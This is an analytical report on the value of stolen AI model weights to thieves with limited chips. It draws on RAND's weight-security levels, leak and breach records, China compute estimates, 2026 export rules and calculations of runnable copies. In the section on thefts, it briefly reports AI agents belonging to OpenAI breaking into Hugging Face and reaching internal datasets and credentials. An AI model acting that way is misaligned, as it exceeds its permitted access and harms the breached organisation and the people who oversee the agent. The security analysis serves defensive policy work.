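# Whether stolen AI model weights can replace the computing power a thief lacks

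## What stolen weights contain and what they leave out

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of an architecture, which is the design of the calculation, and weights, which are the billions of numbers that fill in the design. Anyone who has both parts and suitable chips can run the model. Developers use vast amounts of computing power, or compute, to train a model and produce good weights, but the weights are stored in a file that can be copied at almost no cost. A thief who copies the weights of a leading model therefore gets the result of that training without owning the chips it required. How far this makes up for the thief's lack of chips matters to governments that restrict exports of AI chips and to companies deciding how much to spend on guarding their models.

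Lennart Heim, an information scientist at the research organisation RAND, discussed the value of stolen weights in *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, a ChinaTalk podcast interview from around the end of 2024. Training a system may take tens of thousands of GPUs (the specialised chips that do most AI work), he said, but the result is a file of a few gigabytes or terabytes, and whoever gets the file can "reduce or even bypass the need for GPUs entirely". But he later said that a developer with ten times a competitor's compute has in effect ten times as many AI agents, or "employees", working for it.

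Heim's two remarks can both be right, though they seem to conflict, because they concern different uses of chips. One suggests that a stolen file removes the need for chips, so a shortage would stop mattering on the day of the theft. The other treats chips as workers, so a thief with a tenth of the victim's chips would have a tenth of the victim's workforce, even with the file.

### Where the compute goes

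Analysts count compute in chips, chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) or FLOP (single arithmetic operations). A developer uses it for training, research experiments and inference (running the finished model to get answers).

A thief who has the weights file skips all the computation that went into training the model. During training, the model reads text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and guesses each next token. The training program compares the guess with the real text, works out which way to move each weight to improve the guess, and shifts all the weights slightly. It repeats this across an enormous body of text. Further stages follow, such as reinforcement learning, in which the program rewards answers that turn out well. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cited an estimate of thousands of GPU-years for GPT-4, and reported training costs of $78 million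 for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Heim thought that future systems might need millions of chips.

Before and during a large training run, researchers run experiments to test changes to the design, the data or the training procedure, and keep what works. According to Heim, advances in efficiency often come from large-scale experiments, which compete with paying customers for the same chips inside each company. A thief saves some of this computing power, because using the stolen model doesn't require repeating the experiments that shaped it. But the weights don't include a record of the ideas that failed, and the thief would still have to run every experiment for a successor model.

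Stolen weights spare a thief the computation used in training, but running the model (inference) takes the thief as much computation as it takes the developer. The chips that hold the weights in memory must perform a fresh calculation for every token they write, for each user and each task. Heim's example was a developer that could serve ten million people but serves only one million because it lacks chips. The computation needed per task has also been rising, since newer models get better answers by generating more tokens before they reply (inference scaling).

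These activities overlap. Developers use trained models to write practice material for new ones and to grade their answers, so training involves a good deal of inference. A thief can use a stolen model the same way on their own chips.

RAND's figures allow a rough sum. It put the compute for inference at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. (The report converts this into $0.0065 "per word", which must be a slip: at four tokens to three words, that is roughly the price of a thousand words.) Let *T* be the cost of training, *c* the cost of a token, and *N* the number of tokens that somebody wants from the model. Leaving experiments aside, a developer pays *T* + *cN* and a thief pays *cN*. The theft therefore saves this share of the total:

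*T* / (*T* + *cN*)

If *T* is GPT-4's $78 million training cost and *c* is half a cent per thousand tokens, a thief pays $5 million to generate a trillion tokens and saves 94% of what the developer would have paid. The saving falls to 50% at 15.6 trillion tokens and 9% at 156 trillion.

How soon a thief reaches such quantities depends on how the model is used. A million people who each use 10,000 tokens a day, or about 7,500 words, would take more than four years to use 15.6 trillion. A million automated agents that each use a million tokens a day, as an agent on long tasks might, would take sixteen days.

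This calculation is rough. Its prices date from 2024 or earlier and are for a model that newer ones have long surpassed, and half a cent was RAND's upper figure. A thief who cannot buy chips freely also cannot turn dollars into compute at the market rate. Still, the theft saves *T* only once, while *cN* grows with every use. Heim's remark about bypassing GPUs fits a thief who wants a modest amount of output from a very capable model, and his remark about employees fits one who wants to run the model as a workforce.

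### What comes with the file

The weights contain what the model learned, including skills such as writing software or reading Chinese. The model does not consult its training text when it runs, so the thief does not need that text. When customers send requests to a commercial model on the developer's computers, the developer can watch for misuse and close accounts, but it cannot supervise a stolen copy running elsewhere.

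RAND names only two things that a thief still needs to use the weights, the architecture and compute for inference. It does not regard the architecture as much of an obstacle, because it is a small amount of information, many employees have to know it, and an expert might infer it from the structure of the weights. For most purposes, an assessor should assume that a thief who has the weights also has the architecture.

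The stolen file includes no chips, and it may not include the serving software, the programs that spread a large model over many chips and process many users' requests together. Good serving software gets more tokens out of each chip, so a thief who has to write a substitute will probably have a higher *c* than the developer, at least at first.

Other gaps matter only if the thief wants to change the model or build a better one. The weights don't include the training data, which for GPT-4 were rumoured to exceed ten terabytes. RAND notes that developers often scrape such data from public sources or buy them from commercial suppliers, so a determined thief could gather much of the same material. Data from a developer's own customers are harder to replace, and Heim counted them among the things any company loses if it can serve only a few users. The weights also leave out the training code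 and the algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for reaching a given result with less compute.

Stolen weights also leave out the expertise of the people who work with them. Heim compared AI with ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chip-manufacturing machines, whose intellectual property has been stolen several times. He said blueprints were not enough because technicians learn to run the machines by working beside others who already know how. He thought this might apply less to AI because the field is much younger. Such expertise hardly matters for running a stolen model, which many engineers outside the leading companies could do, but it may matter much more for training one.

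### Why RAND starts with the weights

Of these things a developer could protect, RAND chose to emphasize the weights, first because of the harm from losing them. Producing the weights takes expensive compute, data and improvements in method. Someone who copies them needs almost none of these ingredients, all of which are needed to reproduce the weights independently.

RAND's other reason was that guarding weights is hard but feasible. The file runs to terabytes, which gives defenders some chance of noticing when it moves, and most people who work with a model never need to read all the weights. By contrast, an engineer can memorize an architecture and leave with it. RAND put architecture, training data and source code outside the scope of its study, but did not claim they are unimportant. Its argument for focusing on weights concerns misuse and commercial loss in general, and does not show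 that weights are worth as much to a thief with a hundred chips as to one with half a million.

The RAND team interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and sorted attackers into five categories by resources and skill. Each category is defined as having all the capabilities of those below it. The team then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is the protection a developer needs against the attacker category with the same number.

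| Level | Attacker it has to keep out | What RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Roughly the protection of an average technology company that uses only widely available tools |
| SL2 | The second category | These attackers have all the amateurs' means and more |
| SL3 | The third category, which takes in hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists | A very mixed group, which RAND rated by its most capable members |
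| SL4 | The fourth category | Experts agreed less about these attackers' abilities than about those of the three lower categories |
| SL5 | Highly resourced operations by states | Such operations are infrequent, and their teams tailor the work to one target |

The largest step is between SL3 and SL4. Of the 38 attack methods RAND assessed, eight were probably out of reach for the lower three categories of attacker but feasible for the fourth or fifth. The categories are thresholds on a continuous scale, and RAND warned that its ratings could well underestimate the most capable attackers.

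RAND's security levels rank thieves by skill, which loosely correlates with how many chips they have, although RAND did not design the levels to measure computing power. An organisation that can defeat SL4 protection is likely to be a state or backed by one, and some states have a great many chips. Amateurs who get past SL1 will usually have few. Skill is a poorer guide when an insider is involved, since a disgruntled employee may own no chips and pass the file to someone who owns many. If a thief posts the file online, the thief's skill is no guide to how many chips its users have, because anyone can download it.

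### The record of thefts and leaks

RAND counted at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. According to training material from the security company Snyk, Meta intended LLaMA for academic research under strict access controls, but someone with authorised access shared the weights online. Since Meta was already giving LLaMA to outsiders, the leak is a poor guide to what would happen if someone stole a model that its developer keeps to itself.

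Evidence of secret thefts is scarcer still. On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on their defences and on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their weights. Reuters, which saw the letters, reported that few cases of malicious actors stealing model weights are known (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of the story). The story describes weights as the exact parameters and the code that make a model work, but the code is separate, and a thief of weights may not have it. Khanna believed that China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a single click if it stole the weights of an advanced model.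 His letters, as Reuters reported them, did not estimate the chips that China would need to use such a model.

Alper contrasted the few known thefts with numerous reports by OpenAI and Anthropic of Chinese companies training their own models on the outputs of American ones. This practice, called distillation, requires no copy of the weights. In a joint report on Chinese models published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) likewise attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities "extracted" from American models. None of the report's five headline findings concerns stolen weights, though the report has a classified annex.

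One case has come to light since Khanna wrote. Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 business customers, suffered two break-ins in October 2026. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes the company as saying that for a limited set of accounts the damage extended to "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, by the Chinese journalist 杨 (2026), specifically lists unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers. The intruders therefore probably obtained weights, but these came from customers' unfinished models, and neither article names a frontier developer's model among them.

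The Fireworks intruders also seem to have been after something other than weights. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the company considers its breaches part of a wave of "LLMjacking", in which criminals take over a business's paid access to AI models and resell it. *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) counts at least nine AI developer platforms that disclosed incidents in October, and three more in the first days of November. Investigators at Google's security arm saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access.

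Criminals who hijack an account with access to an AI model can run the model on the provider's chips, and the victim gets the bill. Stolen weights come without any chips to run them. However, the thief keeps the weights for good, while hijacked access lasts until the victim notices. A group that has no chips and wants a few weeks of heavy use may do better with a hijacked account.

The best-known intrusion of 2026 does not add to the count of known weight thefts. In July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to internal datasets and credentials but does not mention stolen weights.

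A short list of known cases is weak evidence that thefts are rare. RAND's report notes that advanced intruders typically stay undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts interviewed for it said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that had stolen a leading model would have good reason to keep quiet. The list does show that nobody outside the intelligence services can point to a thief who took a frontier model, ran it on a known number of chips and got a known amount of work out of it.

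Assessments of stolen weights therefore have to rely mostly on calculation and on the nearest legal equivalent, open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that users can run these models on their own hardware, out of the developer's sight, as a thief would. Some of these models are strong. The Chinese company Moonshot says that its Kimi K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but beats some leading closed models on particular tasks, such as rebuilding software projects from scratch. Anyone with enough chips can load such a model and measure how many tokens per second each chip produces.

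A thief has fewer ways to run a model than someone who downloads an open-weight one. The downloader can hand the model to a commercial host, as the software company Notion did when it had Fireworks serve open-weight models inside its product. A thief who wants to keep the theft secret can hardly do the same, and has to find chips elsewhere.

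## Estimating how much compute the thief has

Judging what a thief can do with stolen weights starts with a number for the thief's compute. Four quantities go into it. *S* is the thief's stock of chips in H100-equivalents, *q* corrects for how well those chips suit the work, *f* is the share that the thief can spare from other work, and *R* is the number of H100-equivalents that the thief can rent. The compute available for the stolen model is then:

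*E* = *f* × *q* × *S* + *R*

Most public estimates are of *S*. The other three deserve as much care, because a bad guess at *f* alone can make the answer wrong by a factor of ten.

### Counting the chips

To convert a chip into H100-equivalents, an analyst divides its rated performance by that of Nvidia's H100. American export rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP). According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), TechCrunch worked out that 12 million TPP comes to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, or about 16,000 per chip. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has a sixth of the H200's power. A building with 600 H20s therefore counts as about 100 H100-equivalents.

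An estimate of how much compute the thief owns also needs a date. The research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks sales of AI hardware, estimates in *AI chip production* that the world's total capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, or roughly 80% every six months. A thief who bought no chips for a year would end it with less than a third of its old share of the world's compute.

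### Correcting for quality

H100-equivalents reflect only how fast a chip does arithmetic. A chip also needs memory to hold the model, enough bandwidth to move data between memory and processor, and links to other chips. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory mounted beside the processor. A shortage of HBM hurts inference more than training.

Inference is often limited by memory rather than arithmetic, because a model writes one token at a time, each depending on the ones before it. For every token, the chip has to read the weights from memory, along with a cache of the text so far, and it then does fairly little arithmetic with them, so the processor is idle much of the time. Serving many users together helps, because the chip can read the weights once for all of them, but each user's cache takes up memory. Once the memory is full, the chip can't serve more users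 at the same time, even if it could do more arithmetic. In training, the whole text is available from the start, so the chip can process thousands of tokens for each reading of the weights, and arithmetic is more often the limit. The difference is one of degree, since large training runs also need a lot of memory and involve some inference.

The H20's rating, for example, is misleading. Nvidia cut the chip's arithmetic speed to stay within American export limits but gave it 96 gigabytes of memory, against 80 for the H100. The 600 H20s that count as 100 H100-equivalents therefore have about seven times the memory of 100 H100s. Someone who wants to run a stolen model rather than train one should value them well above their rating, with a *q* greater than one.

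Epoch AI has tried to capture this with an index of how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent. In the index's standard task, the model has 262,000 tokens of text in its cache and processes about 1,000 new ones per request. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, reports that one GB300, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, has eight times the capacity of an H200, although its lead in peak arithmetic is much smaller. It also reports that in mid-2026 Blackwell chips had half of the world's peak arithmetic and about 73% of its capacity for this kind of work. These figures are calculated, and when Epoch AI checked them with the open-weight model Kimi K3, a GB300 produced only about half the predicted output. Even so, a thief who has only older chips probably has a smaller share of the world's inference capacity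 than of its H100-equivalents.

Links between chips matter most in training, when thousands of chips exchange results continually, but a model too large for one chip also needs them for inference. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Nvidia's links are over ten times faster than the standard connection on the Ascend 910C, a leading chip from the Chinese company Huawei. Huawei has since built a faster network, but with less than half of Nvidia's bandwidth.

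### Finding the free share

Anyone who owns thousands of AI chips usually bought them for some purpose and will be using them when the stolen weights arrive. The best evidence on how busy such chips are comes from two ChinaTalk articles about China. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria added up the sources of chips and estimated a supply of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. In *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, a colleague counted workloads and estimated that Chinese users need about 2.8 million. The two did not share their figures until both had finished.

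If both estimates are right, hardly any Chinese chips stand idle. But the second author admits to a lot of guesswork and notes that errors in the two estimates could cancel out. Demand for compute also depends on its price, so a match between supply and demand doesn't show how much of the work is important.

The free share therefore depends mostly on what the chips' owner is willing to give up. A government could order a company to drop some customers or postpone a training run. It could also use the stolen model for jobs that a weaker domestic model already does, which wouldn't require freeing any chips. But the more companies and engineers handle the model, the harder it is to keep the theft secret. An assessor should use a low *f* if they expect a secret programme, but can use a much higher one if they expect open use.

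### Three illustrative actors

The rest of the analysis uses three hypothetical thieves. For simplicity, it assumes their chips reach their rated performance, so *q* is one. The compute figures include anything they rent.

| Actor | H100-equivalents | Free for the stolen model | Real actors it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | 100 | A criminal group |
| Middle | 5,000 | 5,000 | A middle-sized state or company |
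| Large | 500,000 | 50,000 | A large state under chip controls |

The small and middle actors got their chips for the stolen model and can use all of them. The large actor has other work for its chips, and we assume it would divert 10% of them to the stolen model. So it has 100 times as many chips as the middle actor but only ten times as many for the stolen model.

Criminal groups don't publish their chip holdings, so the figure of 100 chips is an estimate based on what such a group could afford. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters story, reports that sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, or $900,000, for a server with eight H200s at the end of October 2026. At that price, 100 chips would cost about $11 million. A year earlier they would have cost a third as much. A successful ransomware gang could pay either sum,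 though renting would be easier.

Five thousand chips would cost over $500 million at the same price, which suits a state or a sizeable company. Some real allocations are of this order. Among the sales to Chinese firms that the United States has approved, AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 4,000 chips for the carmaker BYD, and CNA's sources say that several large internet companies have each received about 10,000 H200s. (These are comparisons of size only. Nobody has accused BYD of stealing a model.)

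The large actor's 500,000 is about 18% of Zakaria's estimate for China, so it represents what a government might reach through its leading companies, not everything in the country. If Beijing could draw on the whole national stock, the 10% would apply to 2.8 million, which gives 280,000. States outside the controls could catch up with the large actor quickly. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) describes a deal to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year.

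### How much compute China has

Zakaria's central estimate is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. He puts China's share of the world's compute at about an eighth, using Epoch AI's global figure of 20 million H100-equivalents. The share is actually closer to a seventh, but the difference is small given the width of his range. Most of his total is domestic companies' compute and cloud capacity that Chinese firms rent, with smaller amounts from legal imports and smuggling.

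Other estimates of the share run from 5% to 21%:

- Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. The figure covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland customers bought.
- Epoch AI later used customs records to follow where chips went, which is possible because Taiwan packages nearly all of the advanced ones. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports the result as 18% of chips by number but only about 10% of computing power.
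- Wu Hequan, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, gave 21% of global computing capacity at a conference in September, as Li (2026), in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, reports. He probably had ordinary servers in mind as well as AI chips.

Rented capacity probably explains most of the gap between Zakaria's figure, which includes it, and Epoch AI's 5%, since a count of owned chips leaves it out. The two customs figures differ because China's chips are weaker on average, and an assessor who counts chips without adjusting for their performance will overestimate China's computing power by nearly double. Zakaria's definition is the most useful for a question about stolen weights, because a thief can run a model on any chip they can access, whoever owns it.

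Domestic chip production adds less to the total than its political prominence suggests. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026 because it is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). That estimate already includes chips made with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The United States brought HBM under its export controls in December 2024 (Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*). The memory shortage reduces the number of chips China can make, which limits both training and inference, and it also makes some of those chips worse at inference.

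The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* is more pessimistic about Huawei, arguing that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. That implies a starting point under 0.5%, which is consistent with Epoch AI's "less than 4%", though the two estimates could differ severalfold. At either figure, China's domestic chips could supply the large actor's 50,000 free H100-equivalents without much trouble.

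Smuggling is harder to measure. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* published a range for smuggled compute with a low end of 290,000 chips. If each is roughly as powerful as an H100, that would be a tenth of Zakaria's total. Epoch AI also found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $300,000 for an eight-chip server, the price CNA's source implies for late 2025, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 85,000 chips. This estimate covers only one of several smuggling routes, and customs values may not match street prices.

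Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had previously denied that such diversion was happening. On 1 December 2026 he testified to members of Congress behind closed doors. Representative Gregory Meeks, quoted in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), said Huang acknowledged that some American AI chips had reached China in violation of the export rules. In Meeks's account, Huang did not say how many.

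Under the controls, Chinese firms couldn't buy the most advanced chips, but they could rent time on them in data centres elsewhere, which was apparently legal until recently. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as demand in China fell. Of the about 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025, around 9 million are available for commercial rent, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. China rents only some of these, and nobody outside the cloud companies can directly observe how many, which is one reason Zakaria's range is so wide.

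### The export rules in December 2026

The United States still bars sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, and the debate has been about the older Hopper chips, which include the H20 and H200. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 by requiring a licence, then agreed that summer to license sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 it went further and allowed sales of the H200, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law the following month. The Bureau, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, now reviews applications for such licences case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them.

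The conditions cap shipments to China at half of what the manufacturer ships to American customers. The chips must also go through a US testing laboratory and incur a 25% tariff there, and buyers must name anyone who will use them remotely. Tang and Tran doubt that American officials can check much of this once the chips are in China. Their view is supported by Reuters' finding that a blacklisted university with close ties to the Chinese military bought H200s in October, recounted in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026).

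The Bureau has approved far more AI chips for sale to China than companies have delivered. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that the Bureau had approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026. Yet on 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the Bureau, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

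Kessler's statement is out of date. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. CNA, citing two anonymous sources, reports that about 600,000 H200s are now stored in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them in. The two figures are hard to reconcile, since $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of any plausible price. Perhaps Nvidia has not yet booked most of the sales, or CNA's sources are wrong.

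The Chinese government is now the main obstacle to Chinese companies getting H200s, because it wants them to use domestic chips. According to a July report in The Information, it might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s, and it wanted companies to train models on them but run the models on Chinese processors. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) adds that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, has to stay outside the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer sending licensed Hopper products, the line that includes the H200, to China. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) notes that Nvidia gave no reason.

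An assessor can treat the Hong Kong stockpile as a reserve that could be put to use soon after a change of policy. If it really holds 600,000 H200s, it would add about a fifth to Zakaria's total. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips are already beyond the reach of American licensing.

Two days after Kress spoke, a new rule on rented compute took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires suppliers to have a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Iran and North Korea among those countries. The threshold is the 12 million TPP mentioned earlier, or about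 750 H100s, at one data centre or across several linked ones. The middle actor's 5,000 chips are nearly seven times that, while the small actor's 100 fall well below it. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that until November the Bureau's guidance was that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. The Bureau now maintains that selling such services to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. It repeals an earlier regulation that the government never enforced. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), that regulation included an export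 control on the weights of AI models.

These rules may not last long. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* describes bills that would let Congress block chip licences, require location tracking in advanced processors and restrict remote access by statute. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) covers testimony in which Huang still argues that a complete ban would only speed up China's own chip industry. An assessment written under the December 2026 rules should say so and give its date.

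### Two common mistakes

Analysts often treat a country's total stock as available to the thief. For China, they use 2.8 million when 280,000, or the large actor's 50,000, would be a better starting point, which overstates the number of copies the thief can run by the same factor. The mistake is easy to make because researchers publish totals but not the share that is free. An assessor has to pick a share and then show how the conclusion changes if it is 5% or 50%. Chips in a Hong Kong warehouse belong in a forecast but can't run anything today.

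Leaving out rented compute makes the estimate too low. A criminal group may own no AI chips, so an assessor who counts only owned chips would conclude that stolen weights are useless to it. For a Chinese company, the same assessor would miss rented capacity in Malaysia or Singapore that may be larger and newer than what the company has at home. The November rule will reduce this capacity, but it doesn't restrict small rentals. Months before the rule appeared, Tang and Tran warned that users can stay under such thresholds by spreading work over many small rentals. Separate copies of a model are easier to spread out this way than a training run.

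Rented chips are less dependable than owned ones, however. Cloud companies meter what their customers use and can cut them off at any time, and renting could also expose the theft. An assessor can therefore count *R* in full for a plan that needs a few weeks and discount it heavily for one that needs a year.

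## Estimating how many copies the thief can run

An assessor who has a figure for *E*, the H100-equivalents available for the stolen model, can estimate the number of copies in two steps. The first is to check that there are enough chips to hold the model in their combined memory. If there are, the second is to divide the number of tokens the chips produce per second by the number each copy uses per second.

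Developers rarely publish the size of closed models, but Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model released in October 2026, is a good stand-in. Mistral (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, of which 52 billion are active. Like most large models now, it is a mixture of experts, which means it uses only a few blocks of parameters for each token. The chips have to hold all the parameters in memory but do arithmetic with only about 5% of them for any one token. The total number of parameters therefore determines how much memory the thief needs, while the active number matters more for speed.

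### Fitting the model into memory

The minimum number of chips is

*P* × *b* / *m*

where *P* is the number of parameters, *b* the bytes used to store each one and *m* the memory of a chip. At one byte per parameter, Mistral Large 4 takes up about 1,050 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, and 1,050 / 80 is 13.1, so the thief needs at least 14 H100s. Eleven H20s would do, because each has 96 gigabytes. With fewer chips, a thief could keep part of the model in a server's ordinary memory, but the chips would then spend most of their time waiting for data.

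Running a model at this minimum is impractical because each copy also needs memory for its cache of the text so far. The previous model, Mistral Large 3, has 675 billion parameters and would barely fit on five H200s, which have 141 gigabytes each. vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, a guide to running it with a popular open-source serving program, uses eight. A more realistic minimum for Mistral Large 4 is 16 H100s (two standard servers), which have 1,280 gigabytes in total and leave 230 for caches.

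The thief can also store each parameter in half a byte, which cuts the minimum to seven H100s. According to vLLM, the half-byte version of Mistral Large 3 did worse on texts longer than about 64,000 tokens. It also ran no faster than the one-byte version on H100s, which lack the circuits for such low-precision arithmetic.

A single set of weights can serve hundreds of copies, because the chips process many requests in one batch. Dividing the thief's chips by 14 therefore gives the number of sets of weights they can hold, which is at most seven for the small actor's 100 H100s, and not the number of copies. The memory minimum shows only whether the thief can run the model at all. All three actors have enough memory to run Mistral Large 4, though a criminal with one eight-chip server of H100s would have to use the half-byte version and would have little room left for caches.

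### From tokens to copies

Once the model fits, the number of copies is

*K* = *E* × *w* × *u* / *v*

Here *w* is the number of tokens per second that one H100-equivalent generates, *u* is the share of the day the chips are busy, and *v* is the number of tokens per second each working copy needs. *K* is an average over the day.

The worked example rests on four assumptions:

- Each copy writes 20 tokens per second, or about 15 words, which is faster than most people read.
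- The chips are busy all day, so *u* is 1.
- Conversations are short, a few thousand tokens each, so caches take up little memory.
- One H100 writes 400 tokens per second with Mistral Large 4.

The last assumption comes from MLPerf, the industry's standard speed test. In September 2025 Nvidia published results for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, on its Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200. Each chip generated 1,253 tokens per second when all the requests were available in advance and 556 in conditions that imitate a live service. The lower figure is safer for copies that must respond promptly. DeepSeek-R1 has 37 billion active parameters and the Mistral model has 52 billion, so each Mistral token takes about 1.4 times as much arithmetic, which lowers the estimate to roughly 400 tokens per second (556 / 1.4). MLCommons, which runs the tests, did not verify the Hopper results.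 Nvidia also has a commercial interest in making its older chips look slow, so the true figure could well be higher.

With these numbers, each H100 runs 20 copies. The small actor can run 2,000 copies on its 100 chips, the middle actor can run 100,000 copies on its 5,000 chips, and the large actor can run a million copies on the 50,000 chips it can spare.

A million copies is in line with an estimate by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic. He said in 2024 that the chips used to train a frontier model could run "millions" of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The copies he described are probably faster than the ones in this example, and he assumed many more chips than the large actor's 50,000.

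Newer chips do much better than their rating suggests. In July 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave reported 6,496 tokens per second per chip for DeepSeek-R1 on Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell chip that counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. Its system was handling 16,384 requests at once on 68 chips, or 27 tokens per second for each request. After the same corrections for rating and model size, CoreWeave's per-chip figure comes to about 1,850 tokens per second per H100-equivalent, more than four times the Hopper figure. The chips alone don't account for the whole gap, because the two tests differ and a year of software improvements separates them. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* gives an even higher result from the spring, about 2.49 million tokens per second on 288 chips, or more than 8,600 each, but all the requests in that test were available in advance.

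The table shows how far the answer moves for the three actors. The paragraphs after it explain the two rows on long agent sessions.

| Case | Small (100) | Middle (5,000) | Large (50,000 free) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short conversations on H100s | 2,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Short conversations on GB200s of the same total rating | 9,300 | 460,000 | 4,600,000 |
| Long agent sessions on H100s | 70 | 3,700 | 37,000 |
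| Long agent sessions on H20s of the same total rating | 960 | 49,000 | 490,000 |

### Batching, idle hours and long contexts

Making each copy write faster reduces the number of copies a chip can run by more than the gain in speed. A chip is most efficient when it reads the weights once for a large batch of requests, but in a large batch each request has to wait for the others. Morph's *InferenceX, explained*, a vendor's page that passes on independent test results, gives figures for Kimi K3 on Nvidia's B300. The chip processes 6,083 tokens per second if each user gets 50 per second, and 2,027 if each user gets 200, so at four times the speed it can serve only a twelfth as many users. A thief would have far fewer copies than the table shows if the work were urgent, but might have several times more if it could be left running overnight.

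An assessor shouldn't put Morph's totals straight into the formula, because they almost certainly include tokens that the model reads as well as those it writes. The test replays the sessions of coding agents, which reread their earlier text at every step. Reading is much cheaper than writing. Mistral charges thirty times as much for tokens that its model writes ($2.10 per million) as for tokens that it rereads from the cache ($0.07 per million).

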